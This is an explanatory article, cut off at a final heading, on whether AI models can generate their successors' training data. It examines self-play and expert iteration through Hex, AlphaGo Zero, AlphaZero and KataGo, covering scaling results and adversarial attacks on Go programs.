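# Can AI models generate the data their successors learn from? The evidence from self-play and expert iteration

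## What is a self-generated data loop, and what could its record prove?

In a self-generated data loop, an AI model generates data, some procedure selects or improves that data, and the model or its successor trains on the result. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how search generated good example moves, a neural network trained on them, and the improved network guided the next round of play. Language models have been trained in such loops since at least STaR (2022), which trains a model on its own worked solutions when they reach the right answer.

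Interest in such loops has grown because language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and that supply is finite. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable public stock at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends held, a period that has now begun. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, add that once a model performs as well as the people who correct it, their corrections may give little guidance on how it could improve further.

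AI systems already do part of the work of AI research. If they come to do most of it while human data run short, can they also generate the data their successors learn from? *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues that data shortages would slow such progress but not stop it from accelerating. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, disagrees in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. He argues that the many skills of AI research each take real-world experience to learn, and that much of the relevant data does not exist yet. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call it unclear how far generated data can train the next models, though they think the shortage may be a friction rather than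 a fundamental barrier. People on both sides use AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, in their arguments, so it matters a good deal what a loop of that kind does and what its success would prove.

### Four steps

Every loop of this family runs through the same cycle:

1. Generate. The current model produces many outputs, such as moves in a game, solutions to a mathematics problem, or programs.
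2. Improve or select. Some procedure turns those outputs into a set that is better than the model's typical first attempt.
3. Train. The model learns to produce outputs like the better set directly, without the procedure's help.
4. Repeat, with the new model as the generator.

Most of the improvement comes from step 2. Without it, the model trains on a plain sample of its own output, which already follows the model's own probabilities and so, on average, gives it nothing new to learn. This training can also do harm, because any finite sample misses some rare outputs, and the next model then sees fewer of them. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that naive repetition leads to a plateau or degeneration. But they note that extra computation, used for search or for many attempts, may lift the outputs above the model's usual level before training begins.

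A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. In Go, the situation is the board and the action is a move. In a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The base model is the pretrained language model from which a loop starts. It has usually been trained on a large share of the internet, which is easy to forget when people describe a loop as running without human data.

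An improvement operator is any procedure that turns a policy's output into something better than its first attempt. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) built a loop around such an operator in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and named the method expert iteration. They applied it to Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite edges. The expert was a slow tree search that looked ahead through possible continuations, and the apprentice was a fast neural network that learned to imitate it.

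One preparatory experiment shows the mechanism. The network first learned from a search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. It ended up about level with that search, winning 87 of 162 games against it, although it picked its moves with no lookahead. The network was then placed inside the search to steer the simulations towards promising moves, and the combined player beat the original search in 97% of games. Consulting the network made the search about half as fast, so the fair comparison is with a plain search given twice as many simulations, which beat the original in only 56% of games.

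A better policy makes a better operator, which makes better training data. Anthony and colleagues state that the gap between apprentice and expert limits how much one round can add, and that the apprentice's skill at copying determines how much of that gap it closes. When the operator can no longer beat the policy it started from, we have no reason to expect the loop to keep improving, however much data it produces.

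For a language model, the operator is often plain sampling plus a verifier, which is whatever decides whether an output is good, such as the rules of a game, a known answer, a proof checker, a set of unit tests or another model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves "verifier" for checks that come with guarantees and calls a learned or prompted grader a "judge". The wider sense is more common, but the distinction matters because training on outputs approved by a proof checker is very different from training on outputs approved by a chatbot.

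The training step takes one of two forms. Imitation adjusts the model to make a fixed set of example answers more probable. It maximises the average of log p(y|x), where x is the problem, y is the example answer and p is the model's probability. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answer y, a reward r(x, y) scores it, and training maximises the average reward. Imitation therefore needs someone who can already do the task, while reinforcement learning needs only a way to tell when the task has been done.

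In a data loop, imitation and reinforcement learning are nearly the same. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) draw answers from the current model, then train it to maximise the average of r(x, y) log p(y|x). If the reward r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model learns to imitate only the right answers. The remaining difference is timing. Standard reinforcement learning keeps drawing fresh answers from the latest version of the model, while their loop collects a large batch from a frozen version and trains before collecting again, which is easier to run with very large networks.

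### Sixteen attempts at a problem

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a collection on any one attempt. It makes 16 independent attempts at each problem, and a perfect verifier checks them. All 16 attempts fail with probability 0.9^16, or about 0.19, so the model finds at least one correct solution to about 81% of the problems. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct, so here pass@1 is 10% and pass@16 is about 81%.

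The loop depends on the gap between the single-attempt and 16-attempt success rates. The 16 attempts yield an average of 1.6 correct solutions per problem. If the model trains on those and the other 14.4 attempts are discarded, its single-attempt rate can rise. If it rose to 20%, the next 16 attempts would solve 97% of problems at least once. The rate may not rise on new problems, since the model can also memorise the solutions it trained on, so a fair measurement uses problems left out of training.

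If the success rate on a problem is zero, the loop gains nothing however many attempts the model makes, because the verifier has no correct solutions to pass on. A success rate of 100% is no use either, because the filter removes nothing and the model trains on its ordinary output. In practice, a success rate of zero is also hard to distinguish from a very low one. A problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts will almost always look impossible after 16.

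Assuming a uniform 10% chance of success overstates how much repeated attempts help. Suppose instead that the model solves half the problems 20% of the time and the other half never. The average is still 10%, but 16 attempts now solve only about 49% of the collection, and more attempts can never raise that above 50%. Real models are closer to this second case. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a model from that year solved 15.9% of the real software issues in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If every issue had carried the same 15.9% chance, 16 attempts would have been enough to solve about 94%. These scores are now dated, but the paper's more important finding is that the share of problems solved often grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each equal increase in that share requires multiplying the number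 of attempts by a constant factor.

The perfect verifier is also a simplifying assumption. If it accepted just 5% of the wrong attempts, the 16 tries would yield, on average, 0.72 wrong solutions and 1.6 right ones, so nearly a third of the training set would be wrong. A small error rate does this much damage because wrong attempts far outnumber right ones, especially on hard problems, where a loop could improve the model most.

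### Answers, problems and judgements

A loop may be called "self-generated" because it generates its own answers, its own problems, or its own judgements of which answers are good. Few of the famous cases generate all three. Yang and colleagues count a system as self-improving if the cycle runs without continuing human annotation, even when an outside teacher model or verifier takes part. This definition is reasonable, but it covers very different systems.

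In AlphaGo Zero, the program chose the moves and its own play produced the positions, but the rules of Go determined the winner. The loop used by Singh and colleagues generated less. The model wrote solutions, while existing datasets supplied the problems, along with the known answers and unit tests used to decide which solutions to keep. Singh and colleagues list among their method's limitations that a new task needs a moderately sized set of problems collected from people and a reward function that someone has designed or trained. In some later systems a model also poses the problems, and in others it grades its own work. Evidence that a model can generate answers is little evidence that it can generate problems or grades.

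Writing good problems is a skill of its own. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave five current AI agents a benchmark task and the record of a target model's attempts at it, and asked each agent for a new task, with its own verifier, from which the target model could learn. The target then tried the new task six times. The task could count only if the target succeeded at least once and at most four times, which applies the rule from the 16-attempt example about problems a model never or always solves. No agent scored above 20 out of 100 in the standard 45 minutes. Between 75% and 85% of the tasks failed on difficulty alone.

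One of the five agents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was also the target model, so it was the only one writing problems for itself. It wrote tasks of the right difficulty more often than the others but still came last, because most of those tasks had disqualifying defects. Luo and colleagues attribute this to staying too close to the original task, because a near-copy tends to have the right difficulty but nothing new to learn.

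The scores may overstate the problem for a self-sustaining loop. A loop can discard four tasks in five if tasks are cheap to produce, and the strongest agent did substantially better when given four times as long, though the cost of each usable task barely changed. The benchmark measures that cost, which is currently high, but it involves no training run, so it cannot show whether a model would improve by training on the tasks that survive.

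### What a precedent would have to show

A successful loop would be evidence that AI systems could supply their successors' training data only if it showed repeated gains, gains beyond the human data, and transfer to tasks other than the one it trained on.

A single successful round is weak evidence of repeated gains. In the 16-attempt example, the first round collects solutions that the model could already find one time in ten. The model may improve a good deal by training on them and then stop improving. A better test compares several rounds with one large round that uses the same total number of attempts. If the large round does as well, the loop was only a way of doing more sampling. If the several rounds do better, each new model is producing data that the old one could not have produced with as few attempts, which makes a longer run interesting.

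Gains beyond the human data can mean two things, and writers on the subject switch between them. In the modest sense, a model trained on its own solutions does better than the same model trained on human solutions to the same problems. In the ambitious sense, the loop produces data better than anything people could have supplied. Forethought uses "human-quality ceiling" to mean roughly the best data that can be drawn from human experts or from things humans have built, and expects progress to get harder above it because AI must then construct better data from scratch. A language model can pass the modest test while remaining far below that ceiling. The ambitious test is easy to run in Go, because the program can play the best humans, but it is much less obvious how to run it on, say, the choice of a research question.

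Transfer can mean either that a trained network works in a new field or that the learning procedure does. Forethought notes that a network trained on chess is of little use at Go, yet the same procedure, AlphaZero, learned both games. This is evidence that the procedure is general, but it has to be run afresh in each new field, and the field has to supply problems and a way to check the answers. Board games come with both, but success at them doesn't show whether AI research does too.

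Genewein and colleagues list the lack of such a check, which they call the evaluation problem, among the main possible bottlenecks for AI that improves itself. They say nobody yet knows how to build feedback that covers general intelligence, still works above the human level, and can grow as fast as the systems it measures. Almost all the existing evidence comes from an easier case, which Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed outside check. They distinguish it from open-ended self-improvement, where the system also changes the standard by which it judges itself, and nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey study the bounded kind.

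## How did AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn from their own games?

Board games are the cleanest case of a training loop with a fixed outside check, because the rules determine who won. In 2017, Anthony and colleagues built such a loop for Hex, and DeepMind independently built one for Go. The Hex group estimated that DeepMind used about 100,000 times as much computation as they did.

### Expert iteration in Hex

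In each round of expert iteration, the apprentice network plays against itself to produce a set of positions, and the expert search finds strong moves for each one. A new apprentice trains on those moves and then guides the expert's search in the next round. Through training, the network learns to generalise from the searched positions to ones that have not been searched.

These records can contain just the move that the expert chose, or the share of its simulations that went to each move. In a test with 100,000 expert moves, networks trained on the two kinds of record mispredicted the expert's choice about equally often (47.0% and 47.7% of the time, respectively). Yet the network trained on shares was stronger by about 50 Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The shares show when two moves are nearly as good as each other, so training can concentrate on the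 decisions where a mistake matters most. AlphaGo Zero also learned from shares.

On a small 9×9 board, the final Hex player beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, in 75.3% of games when both ran 10,000 simulations a move, and in 59.3% when MoHex ran 100,000. Stronger versions of MoHex already existed. Later apprentices, playing without search, also comfortably outperformed experts from earlier in the run, which is more interesting for the question of self-generated data. An apprentice that learns from one fixed teacher can do little better than match it, so this improvement had to come from repeating the loop.

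### How AlphaGo Zero picks a move

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single neural network with two outputs, written (p, v) = f(s). The input s is the current board, the seven boards before it and the colour to play. The earlier boards are included because Go forbids repeated positions, so the current board alone does not determine which moves are legal. The output p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. The output v is a forecast of the result for the player to move, given as a number between −1 and +1. The network's weights, θ, start at random, so play in the first games is nearly random.

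The improvement operator is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. For every move in the tree, the program stores the network's original probability P, a visit count N, and the average value Q of the positions that simulations have reached through that move. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest Q + U, where

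U = k × P × √(total visits to all moves from that position) / (1 + N)

and k is a constant that sets how much the search explores. U is large for moves that the network rates as probable and that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it once, and that value updates Q for every move on the path. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also used rollouts, which are fast games played out to the end to see who wins. AlphaGo Zero dropped them and relied on the network.

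Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B a probability of 0.1. After 100 simulations, A has 80 visits and an average value of 0.1, while B has 4 visits and an average value of 0.3. With k = 1, A scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.17, and B scores 0.3 + 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.5, so the next simulation goes to B. If B keeps getting high values, it will collect most of the visits. After 1,600 simulations, B might have 1,200 visits and A might have 200.

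The program then converts the visit counts into search probabilities, written π, which are 0.75 for B and 0.125 for A here. The search has reversed the network's initial probabilities, which made A six times as likely as B. The network can learn from a reversal like this. As *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out, a search too brief to overturn many of the network's first choices adds positions to the training set, but the network learns little from them.

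Self-play also needs variety, since two copies of the same network would otherwise tend to repeat the same games. For the first 30 moves of each game, AlphaGo Zero chose moves at random, in proportion to how often its search had visited them. After that, it played the most visited move. It also added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that any legal move could be tried.

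### Learning from the search and the result

At the end of a game, the program scores the final board under the rules and stores every position along with two targets. One is π, the search probabilities at that position. The other is z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the network's forecast. To compute −π·log p, the program multiplies each move's search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, adds up the results and reverses the sign. The total is smallest when p equals π. In the example above, move B contributes about 1.7 to the loss when the network gives it a probability of 0.1, but only about 0.2 at 0.75. In the last term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and c is a small constant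 (0.0001). This term discourages large weights, which helps to prevent the network from merely memorising its training games.

The target π comes from a search that gets its values mostly from the network, so it could in principle reinforce the network's own errors. The other target, the game result z, comes from the rules and corrects the value estimates that later searches depend on. This correction matters because tree search does not automatically improve play. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) makes the improvement conditional on sufficiently accurate values, and *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that a better score under approximate values does not by itself guarantee better play.

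DeepMind therefore tested each new network before using it to generate games. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network, combined with search, played 400 games against the best player so far, and replaced that player only if it won more than 55% of them. A new player of equal strength would pass this test by luck about one time in fifty. Each best player generated games in batches of 25,000, and training drew on the most recent 500,000 games. The test was probably more a precaution than a necessity, since Anthony and colleagues did without one in Hex and DeepMind later removed it from AlphaZero.

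### Two runs and a human-trained rival

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. If a game lasts 200 moves, the total is about 1.6 trillion simulations. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and taken several months to train. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, and it used 4 TPUs (Google's AI chips) while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

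DeepMind then started again from random weights with a network about twice as deep, and had it play 29 million games against itself over about 40 days. This version beat AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games, by 89 games to 11. Master is a better comparison than AlphaGo Lee for judging how much human data helps, because it used the same network design, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero but began its training with human games. However, Master also kept hand-designed inputs and rollouts, so the match does not isolate the effect of the human games. It does show that a program trained without human games can surpass anything people could have taught it.

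A more controlled comparison used two networks of identical design. One learned from self-play for three days, and the other learned to imitate amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. When Silver and colleagues tested both on professional games, the imitation network predicted the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, against 49.0% for the self-play network. Yet the self-play network became the stronger player within 24 hours and ended up much stronger. Imitation rewards a network for predicting a person's move whether or not the move is good.

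The paper's main text reports that the human-trained network was also better at predicting who won the professional games, but the published table shows it was worse, with a squared error of 0.207 against 0.177 for the self-play network. This discrepancy doesn't affect the result on playing strength. A more serious limitation is that the human dataset was fixed and came from amateurs, while self-play kept producing new and stronger games. Training on self-play games beat training on this dataset, but that doesn't show it would beat the best possible use of human data.

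AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and later favoured previously unknown variations. Human players learn early on to read ladders, which are long chases across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned this much later in its training.

### How much the search adds

DeepMind rated the final players in a tournament at 5 seconds a move. The same network appears twice, with and without its search:

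| Player | Human games in training? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run, with search | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run, network alone | No | 3,055 |

Without search, the program played the network's most probable move. Search added 2,130 Elo points. Taken literally, that lead means odds of more than 100,000 to 1, which no match could confirm, but the gap is clearly enormous. The program can learn from its own games because search finds much better moves than the network does alone, so the network can improve a great deal by learning to copy them. The searches used in training took about 0.4 seconds instead of 5, so their advantage over the network was probably smaller.

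After 40 days of training, the network without any lookahead came within 90 Elo points of AlphaGo Fan, which had used search and 176 graphics chips to beat the European champion in 2015. It was still far weaker than the same network with search, because whatever the network learns is also used in the next search. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) describes mathematically how search changes the network's move probabilities. The search's visit counts approximate the solution to an optimisation problem that favours high-value moves but penalises straying too far from the network's original probabilities.

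Later work on chess also suggests that the strength of the search matters more than the network inside it. *Chessformer* (2026) describes training new networks on self-play games like those of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero. In initial experiments, the new networks reached nearly the same strength whether the games came from an older type of network or from their own type.

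Training may not need such an elaborate search, however. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained a network only to estimate the values of positions. For each position, their program looked one move ahead and used the best value, according to the current network, as the training target. They tested it on Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, where a perfect solver can check every estimate. The network's values were more accurate than those of an AlphaZero-style program trained on the same number of examples, and its play was competitive with much less computation.

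Looking one move ahead is still an improvement operator, though a very small one. Tree search also still helped turn good value estimates into strong moves. Boige and colleagues have only preliminary results for Othello and 9×9 Go, so it is unknown whether such a simple method could have reached AlphaGo Zero's level on the full board.

### One procedure, three games

AlphaZero tested whether the procedure would work outside Go. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues removed several features that were specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had multiplied its training data eightfold by rotating and reflecting the board, which would not work in chess because pawns only move forward. It had also predicted a win or a loss, whereas AlphaZero predicts an expected result, with a draw counting as 0. AlphaGo Zero had used a new network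 to generate games only if it won more than 55% of games against the current best network. AlphaZero continually updates a single network and always uses the latest version to generate the next games.

The network design and settings were the same across the three games, except for the amount of exploration noise and the schedule for the size of the training steps. Each game had its own network, trained from random weights.

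| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 12 hours | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | Won 61% of games |

In chess, AlphaZero took about 57% of the points against Stockfish, a lead of only about 50 Elo points, although frequent draws at this level shrink rating gaps. It examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, because its network directed the search towards a few promising lines. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. The programs ran on different kinds of chip, so their computing power cannot be matched exactly. The Go result is also less impressive than it may look, because AlphaZero's opponent was not the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

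The short training times depended heavily on the hardware. During training, 5,000 TPUs generated games while 16 newer ones updated the network. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is about five years on one chip, and 13 days is nearly 180 years. Producing the data took much more computation than learning from them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), an early version of the paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that each move in a training game took 800 simulations and that chess alone took 44 million games.

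### What people still supplied

DeepMind's summary of these results, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), presents the method as suited to potentially any game of perfect information, where nothing is hidden from the players. AlphaZero used no human game records, but people supplied almost everything else in the learning setup.

Most importantly, the designers supplied the rules. The program could always look up which moves were legal, what position followed from each, whether the game was over and who had won. This gave it a perfect simulator, so the search could try any move from any position with little computation and always get the correct next position.

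Under the rules that people normally use, a Go game has no well-defined score if play stops before the borders of the territories are settled, which could easily happen in early self-play games. DeepMind therefore used Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives a result for any final board, and ended games that reached 722 moves. In chess and shogi, it counted overlong games as draws.

People also designed the network, using a residual architecture developed for image recognition and laying out the inputs as a grid to match the board. Silver and colleagues tested this design by training four different networks on the same set of self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's older type of network with a residual one added over 600 Elo points, and merging the separate move and value networks into one added about 600 more. A large part of AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Lee therefore came from better engineering,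 and the 100–0 score doesn't measure the effect of self-play alone. DeepMind also tuned the search settings using a network from a preliminary run, then tuned them again before the 40-day run.

Later work showed that the search does not need a simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns its own model of a game and searches inside that instead. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go. It also set a record across 57 Atari video games, although extra search helped much less there than in Go, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate. But MuZero still trained on real games, and in the board games the actual rules still determined who had won.

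## Where did the game-playing loops level off, and what did they fail to learn?

AlphaGo Zero gained most of its strength early. Its three-day run overtook AlphaGo Lee halfway through, and Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, note that the training curves of both AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero end in long tails with very little improvement. The 40-day run still finished higher than the three-day one, but DeepMind changed both the network's size and the run's length, so we can't tell from these two runs how much each contributed. Smaller games are more informative because researchers can train hundreds of networks on them and compare the best with perfect play.

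### Strength against compute and network size

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Performance in each run followed an S-shaped curve, rising from random play to a plateau. Jones then identified the best result any network achieved at each level of training compute.

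While those best results were still improving, ten times as much compute added about 500 Elo points. At that rate, a program trained with twice its opponent's compute should win about 70% of their games (Jones rounds this to two thirds). The odds are similar in a simple contest where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. Jones suggests that skill at Hex might amount to a pool of strategies that grows in proportion to compute, but treats the match as a possible coincidence.

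Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play in Hex by about seven, so 9×9 needed about 118,000 times as much as 3×3. That was still less than three hours on one graphics card. A 19×19 board, the size used in Go, is far outside the range that Jones tested, but if the factor of seven held that far, perfect play would take nearly 100,000 years on the same card.

Neumann and Gros ran a similar study on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game of five in a row in which players also rotate parts of the board. They gave each player a strength γ, defined so that player A's expected score against player B is γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B). The Elo rating is then 400 × log₁₀ γ, plus a constant. They found that

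γ ∝ N^0.88 for networks with N parameters, each trained until it stopped improving

γ ∝ C^0.55 for training compute C, spent on a network of the best size for that budget

The exponents were almost identical in the two games. Ten times as many parameters added about 350 Elo points, and ten times as much compute added about 220, less than half of what Jones found for Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, though Jones studied a different game and made networks deeper as well as wider.

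Dividing one exponent by the other shows that the best network size for a given amount of compute, C, grows roughly as C^0.63. With ten times the compute, the network should be about four times larger, and most of the remaining increase should go to more self-play. A larger network that stops training early therefore beats a smaller one that trains until its curve flattens. By this rule, the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero may have been up to 100 times too small for the compute DeepMind used, which would explain the long tails. The estimate is shaky because it applies a rule from small games and simple networks to Go, chess and shogi. A small network also has the advantage of choosing moves faster.

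The Connect Four curves flattened for a different reason. The largest networks came within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver, so they had almost no room to improve.

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained networks on checkers and Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. Strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware networks trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so the decline in Oware was not due to a limit on how well the game can be played.

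Their explanation is based on how often each position comes up in self-play. In the games they studied, the nth most common position appears roughly 1/n as often as the most common one, and networks predict the common positions best. In Connect Four these are openings, which matter a great deal. In Oware, captures empty the board, so many games end in the same few positions, making those common too. During training, the largest network's error on endings kept falling, while its error on early positions fell and then rose again. It apparently lost knowledge about openings while fitting endings that a short search could solve anyway. This explanation is incomplete because removing the late positions from the training data does not fix the problem.

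### How far the public runs went

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so others rebuilt it. Facebook's ELF OpenGo trained on 2,000 GPUs (graphics chips) for about two weeks, and Leela Zero trained on volunteers' computers for several years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which became stronger than ELF after 19 days on about 27 GPUs. KataGo used about 1.4 GPU-years of computation, roughly a fiftieth of ELF's 74. Wu estimates that KataGo was also at least ten times as efficient as Leela Zero, although bugs slowed the first part of Leela Zero's run.

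Wu measured where the savings came from by removing one technique at a time and training for about two days:

| Technique removed | Training time to reach the same strength |
|---|---|
| Full search on a quarter of moves and quick search on the rest | 1.37 times as long |
| Forced trials of unlikely moves, with the wasted ones deleted from the training target | 1.25 |
| Network layers that combine information from the whole board | 1.60 |
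| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Predicting the final score and the owner of each point | 1.65 |
| Inputs and shortcuts written for Go | 1.55 |

Multiplied together, these factors come to about 9. The first four techniques could apply to many games and account for a factor of about 3.6, while the two that rely on features of Go account for about 2.6. Wu suspects that the short test runs understate the total and attributes some of the remaining gap with ELF to differences in implementation.

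These techniques work because they address places where Wu saw the original loop wasting data. A whole game gives the network only one result to learn to forecast, but every searched move gives it a target for its move probabilities. Forecasts therefore benefit from more games, and move probabilities from deeper searches. KataGo plays most moves quickly to finish more games, and trains only on the moves that it searched in full. Predicting who owns each point helps because a loss alone doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged. The same choices may not suit other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* warns that chess may need a different balance between finishing games and searching positions.

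KataGo's public training run began in November 2020 and was still going in mid-2026. By then, volunteers had contributed more than 95 million games, over three times as many as AlphaGo Zero played in 40 days. The networks were still getting stronger, but the project had kept changing their size and design, most recently in April 2026. A strong network released in March 2026 learned mostly from the run's existing games, using a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), so some of the progress came from learning more from old data. The long run of improvement is therefore not evidence that the original setup would have kept producing stronger networks without these changes.

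KataGo's ratings may slightly inflate its gains because its networks play only one another. The ratings also favour large, slow networks because all networks play with the same number of simulations.

Leela Chess Zero followed a similar path. A version built on a transformer, the type of network used in language models, won a major computer chess cup in 2023 (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

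### Why draws compress ratings

As two chess programs approach perfect play, they draw more of their games, so equal reductions in the number of mistakes add fewer and fewer Elo points. Suppose one program wins 15% of its games against another, loses 5% and draws the rest. It scores 55%, a lead of about 35 Elo points. With the same three-to-one ratio of wins to losses and no draws, it would score 75%, a lead of about 190 points.

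AlphaZero's match against Stockfish is an extreme case. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, which implies a lead of about 50 Elo points. If the draws did not count, the lead would be about 565. Stockfish's release notes for version 19 report a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18, even though the new version won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. A flattening curve in chess may therefore reflect the rating scale as much as a slowdown in learning.

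### Beating a superhuman program with weak play

A program can also earn a high rating without learning some parts of the game. AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn ladders, and Wu gave KataGo hand-written inputs that mark stones caught in one. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes how ELF and other AlphaZero-style programs have trouble finding strong moves in handicap games when they start far behind. Learning only from wins and losses gives a program little basis for choosing between losing moves. KataGo copes better because it also tries to improve the score.

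*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) found a much more serious gap by training programs only to beat KataGo. Each attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. While searching for a move, it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not see the network's weights.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against it when KataGo played without search. The attacker left a few stones inside KataGo's territory, where a human player would count them as dead, and KataGo then passed too early. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, KataGo lost its points for the whole area because those stones were still on the board. A hard-coded rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

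When Wang and colleagues trained another attacker against the patched KataGo, it found a deeper flaw. The attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. Training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is superhuman. With 10 million simulations, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

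The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. But a Go expert on the team learned the trick from its games and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert even won after giving the bot nine free stones, normally an overwhelming advantage. People have also used the trick to beat ELF, Leela Zero and other strong programs, so the flaw is not unique to KataGo.

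KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the attack was under way. This worked against the original attacker, but not against retrained ones. Tseng and colleagues then tested further versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, attacker and defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

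| Program attacked | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

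The attackers differ from row to row, so the table doesn't rank the defences, but none of the defences closed the gap. Another attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 simulations with a trick that didn't involve a ring. These tests stop at May 2024, and KataGo has since adopted much stronger networks, so the current size of the gap is unknown.

The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only against a copy of itself has little incentive to explore strange positions. If neither copy builds vulnerable rings and attacks them, no game result corrects the network's evaluation of them as safe. But missing positions can't be the full explanation. Even after training on many rings, the networks misjudged slightly different ones, although people can easily teach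 beginners the defence.

More training might still fix the problem. Defending against any one known attack takes little compute. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, so a faster way to generate varied attacks could make the training more effective.

### When beating yourself is not progress

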